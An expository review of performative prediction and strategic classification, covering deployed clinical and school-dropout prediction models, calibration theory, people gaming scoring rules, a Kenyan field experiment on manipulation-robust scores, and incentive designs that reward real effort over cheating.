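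### Forecasts that look wrong because they worked

The reverse can happen with the same numbers. Suppose the hospital used to treat nobody, so the model learned to predict 0.7 for slow tumours and 0.3 for fast ones, with an AUC of 0.70. The hospital then starts giving radiotherapy to the patients with low predictions. Survival in the fast group rises from 30 to 50 percent, so 20 more patients survive. But the AUC falls to 0.60, the Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, and the model is no longer calibrated. A hospital that monitored only these figures would withdraw this model, even though using it saved 20 lives, and would keep the earlier one, whose use led to 20 more deaths.

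Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, the change in AUC is informative once you also know whom the hospital treated before:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good prognosis | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Poor prognosis | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
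| Poor prognosis | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move apart. Since only one group's treatment has changed, either the better-off group improved or the worse-off group declined, depending on earlier practice. Real hospitals have many kinds of patients and rarely treat all or none of them. The table is therefore meant as a way to look for damage after a careless deployment, not as a substitute for testing.

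Epidemic forecasts raise the same problem on a larger scale. Many Covid-19 models predicted that cases would grow exponentially, but growth was often only linear. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative paternalism*, cites a comparison of these models that attributes much of the overestimate to people changing their behaviour after hearing the predictions. But the makers of a bad model could give the same explanation, since nobody observed the epidemic that would have happened without the forecast. Repeated overestimates also damage forecasters' credibility, whether or not the explanation is true.

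### A warning system with little to show for it

A school dropout warning is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. If a high-risk label brings a student tutoring or counselling, the student should become more likely to graduate than the prediction implied. Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 features, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labelled about 11 percent of students high risk and 6 percent moderate risk. School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

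*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 eighth-graders with later graduation records. The prediction system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Almost 97 percent of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and just under 70 percent of the high-risk group.

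The scores were much too pessimistic, especially for White students. Among students who graduated at a rate of 80 percent, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school working up from the lowest score would therefore have reached White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out. Successful help, a possible explanation in light of the radiotherapy example, is unlikely to account for the 45-point gap between White students' scores and their graduation rate, because the estimated effects of the labels are far too small.

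The researchers estimated those effects by comparing students just above and just below a cutoff, as in the Yelp study. The department put a margin of error, nearly always about 0.03, around each score and labelled a student high-risk if the top of that range was below 0.785, so the cutoff was a score of about 0.755.

Moving from moderate to high risk raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The data cannot distinguish an effect of 5 points from no effect. An effect of that size would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, so these results do not show that the system failed.

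The comparison also misses some kinds of influence. Counsellors who looked at the scores and ignored the labels would have treated students with 0.754 and 0.756 alike, so any help they gave would not show up as a jump. The researchers' separate test for such influence was also inconclusive.

Earlier randomised trials suggest the same. In one, the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but the researchers report no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the trial also reduced course failure. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

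One possible reason is that a warning can help a student only if the school acts on it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin never gave schools prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and never systematically recorded what they did in response. About two thirds of districts regularly logged in to see the predictions. Nobody knows how often a high-risk label led to extra help, so even a precise estimate of zero effect would not show whether the help didn't work or was never given.

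The study found that the individual predictions may have been unnecessary. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, then tested both on about 40,000 other students. Of the 11 percent of students that the full model ranked as most at risk, 61 percent graduated, compared with 68 percent of the 11 percent picked by the school-level model.

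The full model is more accurate, but the difference may not matter to a school with help to offer. Suppose support adds 5 percentage points to anyone's chance of graduating, as long as that chance is below 95 percent. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11 percent is about 7,150 students. Supporting that many students from either list would produce roughly 360 extra graduates. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of all dropouts, and this concentration makes it fairly easy to identify who needs help. In an interview with The Markup (2023), a news outlet, Perdomo said that a school-level system would also be easier to act on. Measures such as smaller classes and better buildings help whole schools rather than selected students.

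The argument depends on both groups benefiting equally. Students on the school-level list have better attendance and test scores, and they might respond more readily because they are closer to graduating, but nobody has tested this. The list also misses struggling students in good schools. About 10 percent of the students in the test were not on the school-level list even though the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. The authors warn against applying their conclusion to places like New York City, where the pattern of segregation may be very different.

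### Why calibration is always within reach

The radiotherapy model needed only one round of retraining to become calibrated again. Perdomo's 2025 theorem about randomised forecasts explains why calibration is so easy to achieve, even when people react abruptly. Let x be a person's features, p the forecast and y the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The theorem concerns forecasts that satisfy

|average of c(x, p) × (y − p)| ≤ ε

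for every test c in a chosen collection. Each test gives weight to the cases it is meant to check, such as students at one school with forecasts near 0.7. The condition says that outcomes in those cases are neither higher nor lower than the forecasts, on average, by more than a small error ε. If the only test gives every case the same weight, this reduces to what Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani wanted, a forecast that is right overall.

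Their proof needed the reaction curve to be continuous so that it had to cross the diagonal. Perdomo applies the same idea to the forecaster's own past errors. Before each new case, for every forecast p it could announce, the algorithm adds up its previous errors, y − p, giving most weight to those from similar people and similar forecasts. A positive total means forecasts near p have been too low, and a negative total means they have been too high.

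If the total at p = 1 is zero or positive, the algorithm announces 1. No outcome can exceed 1, so the new error cannot add to the imbalance. If the total at p = 0 is zero or negative, it announces 0, because no outcome can fall below 0. Otherwise the total is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must cross zero in between, and the algorithm announces the value of p where it does. Errors therefore never build up systematically in one direction. The average error after n cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many cases cuts it to a tenth.

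The public's reaction doesn't have to be continuous in p, because only the running total does. The method would work even against an opponent who saw each forecast before choosing the outcome. To produce the final predictor, the designer keeps all n rules the algorithm used and picks one at random for each new person.

The guarantee covers only tests that vary smoothly with the forecast. Such a test cannot separate the forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 in the tutoring example, so it does not detect the gap between the two groups' pass rates.

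Perdomo also gives an example in which calibration produces the worst possible loss. In a classroom version, the pass rate is p + 0.01 if the announced forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. The calibrated forecast alternates between 0.5 and a figure just above it. Half the class passes and the Brier loss is 0.25, the highest that any announcement could produce. Announcing either 1 or 0 would cut the loss to 0.01, but announcing 1 would lead 99 percent to pass and announcing 0 only 1 percent. As with the stronger and weaker groups of students, minimising the loss can help people or harm them. Calibration doesn't show whether a prediction helps or harms either, since the retrained radiotherapy model is calibrated too.

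### The case for accuracy

Ortmann reviews a dispute among philosophers of science over whether forecasters should announce whatever figure has the best effect, given that an accurate forecast can do harm. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard hold that influencing behaviour "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Lockdowns do harm as well as good, and reasonable people disagree about how to weigh the two. An epidemiologist who publishes an unlikely worst case to frighten people into staying at home makes that decision for everyone, while appearing only to report the science. Philippe van Basshuysen and colleagues think it fair to praise a model afterwards if it changed behaviour for the better without anyone planning it, but they too oppose building or choosing a model for that purpose.

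Announcing 1.0 also has practical drawbacks. In the class where it raises the pass rate to 0.8, a fifth of the students fail each year after hearing that they were certain to pass. Later classes will hear about this, and the encouragement works only while they believe the figure. The school would also lose a useful guide to how many tutors it needs.

Ortmann replies that forecasters who expect to influence events can't just pretend they won't. Presenting a self-fulfilling forecast as an unavoidable fact is deceptive too. Even if the model includes people's reactions, the forecaster may still have to choose between several outcomes. Ortmann argues that a forecaster who must make such a choice should be able to justify it. This is persuasive for Heitzig's start-up founder, since a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would come true and somebody has to pick one. It is a much weaker defence of announcing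 a figure that will turn out to be false.

The radiotherapy model's forecast of 0.5 for fast-growing tumours was accurate for patients who received radiotherapy, but the hospital used it to decide who should receive the treatment. For that decision, doctors needed two forecasts for each type of tumour, one with radiotherapy and one without. These would have been 0.5 and 0.3 for fast-growing tumours, and 0.7 in both cases for slow-growing ones, which would have made the right decision obvious. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment or the difference between them. Such models are harder to build because they require either large randomised trials with detailed patient data or ordinary records in which no unmeasured factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

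### What to measure after deployment

Whatever the model predicts, its accuracy after deployment cannot show whether using it was a good idea. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from American and European medical regulators nevertheless centres on monitoring predictive performance, and would rather have hospitals track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, including within important subgroups. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital would then see that it had stopped treating patients with fast-growing tumours and that more of them were dying.

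A simple comparison of outcomes before and after deployment can still mislead, because other policies may change at the same time and survival may already be rising or falling. They argue that the best test is a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then compares the average outcomes of all their patients. The trial randomises doctors instead of patients because a doctor who has used the model may apply its lessons to every patient, including those meant to be treated without it. In the radiotherapy example, 50 percent of patients would survive under doctors with the model and 60 percent under doctors without it, a difference that measures the harm without requiring an AUC.

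When a trial isn't possible, researchers can compare people just above and just below a cutoff like Wisconsin's, but this tests the effect only for people close to the cutoff. The students most likely to drop out had scores far below 0.755, so the comparison provides little evidence about them. It also needs a lot of data. Perdomo and colleagues started with 215,000 students, but their main estimate uses only the 1,888 who were close enough to the cutoff. They would have needed roughly four times as many to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 5 percentage points.

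Evaluators also have to wait for the outcome that matters. Wisconsin made its main predictions when students were in eighth grade, at least four years before graduation. The earlier school trials ended after one or two years, so they had to rely on measures such as attendance. A designer should also test a model against the best simple alternative, as well as against doing nothing. Even if the Wisconsin system raised the graduation rate by 5 points among the students it flagged, a list of struggling schools might have done the same without collecting data on individual students.

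## How do people respond to a score they can game?

A bank can allow for the effect of its interest rates on defaults by predicting default separately at each rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the problem is harder when borrowers change the data the bank predicts from, for example by altering their payment patterns. A student who responds to an encouraging forecast becomes more likely to pass, but a borrower who opens an extra credit line to raise a score may be no more likely to repay. The bank then has worse evidence about who will repay.

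People game a score when they change the measured features without changing the quality those features stand for. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so counting books can help an admissions model predict who will do well. Parents who find out that books count can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. In the paper's theory, every change counts as gaming, although some responses do improve the quality itself. Rules that reward real effort therefore need a separate analysis.

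They model the problem as a game with two moves. The designer publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features. A person with features x then chooses new features y to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y),

where f(y) is the value of the decision to that person and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. The designer wants to classify people correctly by their original features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, because one player commits to a move before the other responds. The designer's best rule is the one that makes the fewest mistakes after everybody has responded to it.

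How hard this rule is to find depends on what it costs people to change their features. Suppose that every set of features has a price, and that people who switch to a more expensive set pay the difference. Switching between two sets of the same price is then free, so a rule that accepts one in effect accepts both, and the designer only has to choose a minimum price. Hardt and colleagues prove that for costs of this kind, and for a somewhat broader class, an algorithm can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from examples. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

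They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a link to malware is less likely to get caught, but the review then loses its purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and its assumptions about how hard it is for spammers to change their reviews were partly wrong. But the researchers simulated the spammers' responses, so the test could not show how real spammers would react.

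### Raising the bar

Suppose a college scores applicants from 0 to 10, and those whose original score is 5 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, and each extra point costs 2, so nobody will raise their score by more than half a point. If the college sets the bar at 5, unqualified applicants between 4.5 and 5 will raise their scores to reach it. A bar of 5.5 keeps them out, because reaching it would cost them more than acceptance is worth. Qualified applicants between 5 and 5.5 can still reach the bar, so the college now accepts all the qualified applicants and no others. But these applicants have to raise their scores to get a place that their original scores already justified.

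With 1,000 applicants spread evenly over the scale, the bar has these effects:

| Bar | Unqualified applicants accepted | Spending by unqualified applicants | Spending by qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 5.25 | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Applicants spend 25 in total wherever in this range the college sets the bar, but raising it shifts the spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

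Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, argue that earlier work had ignored this bill because it judged rules only by their accuracy. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted:

B(f) = average of [lowest cost of reaching acceptance], over qualified people.

In the college example, the burden is 0 with a bar of 5, 0.0125 with a bar of 5.25 and 0.05 with a bar of 5.5. The paper proves that any rule more accurate than the one the designer would use if nobody gamed must also impose a higher burden. The proof assumes that reaching a higher probability of being qualified always takes more effort or money. Then every rule is equivalent to a bar on this probability, so the only way to shut out people who game is to raise the bar, which can never reduce the burden on the qualified.

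Beyond 5.5, a higher bar makes the college less accurate as well, so the reasonable choices lie between 5 and 5.5. Milli and colleagues think many designers should choose something in the middle. After a natural disaster, for example, people who need aid may find it very hard to change the features an aid agency looks at, but false claims use up supplies those people need.

### When some people can't keep up

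The college could sort its applicants perfectly because they all faced the same costs. Now suppose a second group of 1,000 applicants has the same spread of scores but faces a cost of 4 for each extra point. Its members will raise their scores by at most a quarter of a point, so a bar of 5.5 rejects qualified applicants who start between 5 and 5.25. Lowering the bar to 5.25 would sort the second group perfectly, but it would admit unqualified members of the first group who start between 4.75 and 5.

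| Bar | Unqualified accepted (costs of 2) | Qualified rejected (costs of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 25 | 0 |
| 5.4 | 10 | 15 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 25 |

No single bar is right for both groups, and designers can rarely use a different rule for each, especially if the law protects group membership. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove a more general version, in which people can have several features and the groups can differ in other ways. They find that the designer's best rule wrongly admits some people in the low-cost group and wrongly rejects some in the high-cost group. In the college example, the two groups are equally large, so all three bars produce 25 mistakes. If the low-cost group were larger, a bar of 5.5 would produce the fewest mistakes, all of them rejections of qualified people in the smaller group.

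Hu and colleagues have in mind cases like the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Wealthier applicants can pay for preparation courses and take the exam several times. Some people can also raise their scores more easily than others for reasons a designer does not expect. Milli and colleagues cite research on universities that pause the tenure clock for a year for any academic, man or woman, who has a child. The policy widened the gap between men's and women's tenure rates, perhaps because fathers got more research done during the pause than mothers, who did more of the childcare.

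Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the group with higher costs, an obvious remedy, can backfire. Suppose the high-cost group is the larger one, so the college uses a bar of 5.25. The college then pays half of this group's costs, reducing them to 2 per point. Everybody can now move up by half a point, so the college raises the bar to 5.5 and stops making mistakes. A subsidised applicant who starts at 5.1 used to pay 0.60 to reach the bar and now pays 0.80. One who starts at 5.3 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.40. Nobody in either group gains from the subsidy, and the college gains only if the extra accuracy is worth more to it than the subsidy costs.

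A higher threshold can burden one group more than another even if both face the same costs. Milli and colleagues studied 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than White borrowers who repaid theirs. If a lender raises its threshold to deter gaming, creditworthy Black applicants therefore tend to need more extra points to qualify. The researchers calculated that the gap in burden grows with every increase in the threshold. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the size of the gap in burden also depends on the cost of each extra point, which the researchers assumed was fixed and nobody had measured.

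### Why less weight can mean more accuracy

People within a group also differ in how easily they can game a score, and the designer usually can't see who finds it easy, so a high score may reflect quality or a talent for gaming. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, and Ian Ball, in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, conclude that the designer should commit in advance to giving manipulable data less weight than the best statistical fit would.

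Suppose a score uses a single feature. Let x be a person's natural behaviour, which is also the quality the designer wants to estimate, and let g be the person's ability to game. The score gives weight β to the behaviour the designer observes. If changing the behaviour by d takes effort d²/(2g), people who maximise their score minus this effort will choose d = βg, so the designer observes x + βg. More weight leads to more gaming and, because g varies from person to person, makes the observed behaviour a noisier measure of x.

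Suppose that x and g vary independently, with variances X and G, and that the designer adds a constant to make the score right on average. The mean squared error is then

(1 − β)²X + β⁴G.

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between people, and the second is the error from rewarding skill at gaming. If X = 1 and G = 2, the possible weights compare as follows:

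| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight β | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to data from before the score existed | 1 | 2.00 |
| Ignore the behaviour | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best fit to the data that the score itself produces | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Lowest error after people respond | 0.5 | 0.375 |

A designer who trains on old data and ignores gaming does worse than one who ignores the behaviour altogether. The performatively stable weight is 0.59, which solves (1 − β)X = β³G, and the performatively optimal weight is 0.5, which solves (1 − β)X = 2β³G. The factor of 2 accounts for the noise that a lower weight would remove, which retraining leaves out.

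The designer has to commit to the lower weight because it will soon look like a mistake. With β = 0.5 people game less, and the weight that best fits the resulting data is 0.67. An analyst who sees only those data will recommend raising the weight, and people who expect the designer to give in will game more from the start. Ball's solution is an intermediary, like a credit bureau, that combines the features into one score and withholds the underlying data so that the decision maker cannot reweight them. With several features, Ball finds that the most accurate score underweights some and overweights others to stay right on average.

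Putting less weight on a behaviour that people can fake does not always improve a score. If the people who find the behaviour easy to fake also tend to have more of the quality being scored, faking it is itself a sign of that quality, and the best weight may be higher than it would be if the two were unrelated.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, turned this theory into a method and tested it on people with real money at stake. Many Kenyan lenders decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones, and in 2018 about 27 percent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that analysed phone use in a similar way but paid cash instead, and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded more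 than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls a person made each week.

In some weeks, participants got a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered to pay a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to a limit. A hundred shillings were worth about a dollar. Participants' responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change. One extra shilling per action would lead a typical participant to send an estimated 29 more texts a week but make only about 2 more calls. Gaming ability also varied widely, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

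With these estimates, the researchers could predict how people would respond to any set of weights and choose the weights with the lowest error after that response. In one simulation, a standard fit had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people reacted to it. The adjusted rule had an error of about 7 in both cases, so anyone comparing the two on training data alone would have picked the wrong one.

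In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings a week for seeming to be a particular kind of person, such as a high earner or someone who does well on an intelligence test. The researchers randomly varied whether payments followed a standard or an adjusted rule, and whether participants could see the rule. Those who could see it got a plain-language formula and a calculator with sliders. Under the standard rule for income, participants earned 0.63 shillings per call they made and lost 0.40 per text they sent. Under the adjusted rule, they earned 0.54 per call and lost only 0.11 per text, because texts are so easy to manipulate. They also lost a separate amount for evening texts.

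They measured the typical gap, in dollars, between what each person received and what the person would have received if the app had known their true characteristics. Across all the characteristics, the results were:

| Rule | Hidden from participants | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | 3.71 | 4.13 |

When participants could see the rule, the adjusted version had an 11 percent smaller error, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone the improvement was 5 percent, which could easily be chance. Revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. Switching to the adjusted version at the same time would have limited the increase to 9 percent.

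This is good evidence that a designer can measure gaming in advance and limit the damage, but the practical gain was modest. People gamed the standard rule much less than the researchers expected. Their model had predicted an error of 7.78 once participants could see the rule. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so before any gaming, paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error only about 1 percent larger than the income rule's. Each rule used at most three behaviours, and each challenge lasted a week, whereas borrowers can study a lender for months.

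Björkegren and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested such a rule on people who were actually trying to game it. In an online appendix dated August 2026, they reanalyse the same data and find that observing each person for only one incentivised week would, on average, have given almost the same cost estimates. This finding matters to lenders who see most applicants only once, but the reanalysis is not a second test of the rules. The researchers also tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments, but the costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones.

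### Does secrecy help?

In the Kenya study, the rules were most accurate when participants could not see them. Even the standard rule had a smaller error when hidden than the adjusted rule had when visible. Without the formula, participants mostly guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Only 38 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75 percent when participants could see the formula.

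The experiment's conditions favoured secrecy, however. Once participants had seen the formula for a characteristic, they never faced a hidden rule for it, and they had little time to experiment. Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who studied an African digital lender for several months using 30 SIM cards and worked out its algorithm. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Secrecy protected that lender from casual gaming but not from the person with the most to gain. Secrecy can also conflict with the law, because the EU's data protection rules entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

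A designer can do worse when people know the scoring rule only partially than when they know it fully. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who can't see the rule and have to estimate it from examples, such as the features of earlier applicants and the decisions they received. The "price of opacity" is the designer's error when the rule is hidden minus its error when the rule is published.

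Suppose the college keeps its bar of 5.5 secret and the original 1,000 applicants, who all pay 2 per point, believe it is 5.4. Qualified applicants between 5 and 5.4 pay to reach 5.4, and those between 5.4 and 5.5 do nothing because they think they already pass. The college rejects all 50, although it would have accepted every one if it had published the bar. A misjudgement of 0.1 therefore makes the price of opacity 5 percentage points. If applicants believe the bar is 5.6 instead, the 10 between 5 and 5.1 give up, and the others below 5.6 pay more than they need to.

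The college could also set a secret bar of 5. This is the best policy as long as applicants don't know the bar and leave their scores alone, because nobody wastes money and the college makes no mistakes. Once the bar leaks, 50 unqualified applicants get in. Secrecy suits a designer who can change the rule quickly after a leak better than one who must keep it for years.

A designer can reveal part of a rule instead of publishing or hiding all of it. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to fairness constraints, such as a requirement to accept the same share of each group. Earlier research had found that publishing a constraint can leave a wider gap between groups than having no constraint, because people who can easily adapt to it do so. Lv and colleagues prove that, in their model, hiding the constraint also does harm. Fewer qualified people get in,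 and both groups spend more on manipulation because they can't tell what they are aiming for.

One proposal is to publish a list of possible constraints without revealing which one is in force. An applicant might start by giving each of four possibilities a 25 percent chance, choose the change that seems best on average, and revise the odds after each decision. In experiments on real and synthetic datasets, this produced smaller gaps between groups and accepted more qualified people than either full disclosure or full secrecy did. But applicants' beliefs provably converge on the true constraint, so the secret is temporary. It isn't clear why the problems of disclosure would not return once people have learned the constraint. Learning also takes repeated applications, and many people apply for a mortgage or a university place only a few times in their lives.

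### How people learn to game

Most of this theory assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues concede that this is unlikely, especially soon after a rule is introduced. They give the example of self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. If knowledge spreads like this, a designer who immediately sets the bar high enough to stop expert gaming burdens honest people to guard against a skill that few applicants have yet. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the bar gradually instead.

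People can also respond by copying others. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) models people who imitate successful applicants and can't foresee exactly how their attempt will turn out. In a numerical example with an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, the decision maker changes the weights in its own objective, which makes manipulation less attractive and reduces unfairness with only a slight loss to the decision maker. In the Kenyan data, participants responded less to deductions than to payments, which is another departure from the simplest models.

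New tools can change how hard a score is to game. Milli and colleagues describe an employer that counts grammatical errors in job applications because careless candidates make more of them. Non-native speakers also make more errors, however careful they are, so the count underrates them. A language model can now correct the text for almost nothing. This improves the employer's prediction for careful non-native speakers by removing a misleading signal, but it hides a real weakness in careless native speakers. Once nearly everybody uses such a tool, the number of errors no longer separates careful candidates from careless ones, and the employer should stop counting errors.

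The damage may be greater while only some people use the tool. Suppose it cuts the cost of an extra point at the college from 2 to 1, but only for half of the applicants. Users can now move up by a full point, so the college needs a bar of 6 to keep out unqualified applicants. That bar rejects every qualified applicant between 5 and 5.5 who doesn't use the tool. The college can avoid this by relying more on things the tool doesn't help with, such as an in-person exam, though applicants would then bear the cost of the exam.

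## When does a score reward real improvement?

A student can raise a mark by copying answers or by learning the material, and a teacher who sees only the mark cannot tell which happened. Copying is gaming, whereas learning is improvement because it changes the underlying quality, which raises both the measured features and the true outcome. A designer who wants improvement has to make it more worthwhile than gaming, and offering larger rewards for good results may not do that.

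Economists call one version of this difficulty the multitask problem, in which rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrated it with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Some teachers cheated, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

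Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and will divide them however the school asks, say 20 hours on basic skills and 20 on creative thinking. The school then adds a bonus for test scores, which depend only on basic skills. An hour spent on basic skills now always earns more than an hour spent on anything else, so the teacher spends all 40 hours on basic skills, even if the bonus is small. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in such a case has no bonus, provided the unmeasured task is essential and people can switch effort freely between tasks. The result holds even if workers don't mind risk, but it assumes they will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

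Bonuses work better when the tasks help each other. If test scores measure the teaching of basic skills without noise, and teachers do some of both kinds of teaching, the best bonus per unit of effort is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on creative thinking, respectively. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are the amounts by which those same efforts, respectively, raise the cost of further effort on creative thinking. If B₁ and B₂ are both 10 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 5. If teaching the basics makes creative thinking easier to teach, so that the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus is 15.

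Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their theory in how firms pay people. Makers of electronic components tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. The theory explains the second pattern by the managers' duty to look after a business whose long-term value is hard to measure. But the firms chose these arrangements, so other differences between the firms could also explain the patterns.

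### Making studying pay

A teacher who cannot measure learning may still be able to reward it if learning raises several marks at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out exactly when this is possible. In their model, a person has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several actions. The designer cannot see the actions, only the features they produce:

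Fᵢ = fᵢ(sum over actions j of αⱼᵢxⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, and αⱼᵢ is how much each unit of that effort contributes to feature i. The function fᵢ always increases, with constant or diminishing returns. The designer publishes a rule that turns the features into a score, and the person divides their effort among the actions to get the highest score. The rule must be monotone, meaning that increasing a feature never lowers the score and that there is always at least one feature whose increase would raise it.

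In their classroom example, the features are a test mark and a homework mark. Suppose returns are constant and an hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks. An hour spent cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour spent copying homework adds 3 to the homework alone. For either piece of work on its own, cheating beats studying. But the final grade is a weighted average of the two:

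| Weight on the test | Grade points per hour of studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Studying is the best use of time as long as neither weight exceeds two thirds. Kleinberg and Raghavan apply the same reasoning to a review site that ranks restaurants by reviews and number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food brings in more real reviews and visitors.

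Balancing the weights cannot always make studying the student's best option. If an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark, it adds 1 point to the grade whatever the weights are. One of the two weights must be at least a half, so an hour of cheating on that piece of work adds at least 1.5 points. A more elaborate formula, such as extra credit for doing well on both, would not help either. Instead of studying for an hour, a student could spend 20 minutes cheating on the test and 20 minutes copying homework, get the same two marks, and have 20 minutes left to raise them further.

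### The substitution test

This argument works for any number of actions and features. To test whether a rule can induce people to put all their effort into action j, the designer calculates the least effort that could replace one unit of it without lowering any feature:

κⱼ = minimum of Σₖ yₖ, subject to Σₖ αₖᵢyₖ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i and yₖ ≥ 0.

The minimum effort needed to match one unit of effort on action j across every feature is never above 1, because an action can always replace itself. If the minimum is below 1, no monotone rule can induce any effort on action j. A person who planned to use that action could switch to the substitutes, keep every feature at least as high, and use the leftover effort to raise their score.

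If κⱼ equals 1, a suitable rule exists, and the proof constructs it. Calculating κⱼ means solving a linear programme, a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. Every such minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual problem is to find feature weights that make a unit of action j earn as much as possible, subject to no action earning more than 1. If κⱼ is 1, the dual's optimal value is also 1, so some set of weights makes action j earn 1 while no other action earns more.

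When studying adds 2 to both marks, giving each mark a weight of 0.25 makes studying earn 1 and either form of cheating earn 0.75. When studying adds only 1, a weight above one third on either mark makes cheating earn more than 1. Both weights must therefore be at most one third, so studying earns at most two thirds, which matches the 40 minutes of cheating that could replace an hour of studying. Diminishing returns change which weights work, but not whether such weights exist, because they scale both sides of each constraint in the substitution test by the same factor.

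Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem extends this to mixtures of actions. If a monotone rule can induce a given division of effort, so can a linear rule, and an algorithm can find its weights efficiently. If no weights work, a teacher should therefore change what the marks measure or make cheating harder, rather than look for a more complex formula. For example, suppose studying adds 1 to each mark, and supervision cuts the gain from cheating on the test from 3 to 1.2. Studying is then the best choice if the test counts for between two thirds and five sixths of the grade.

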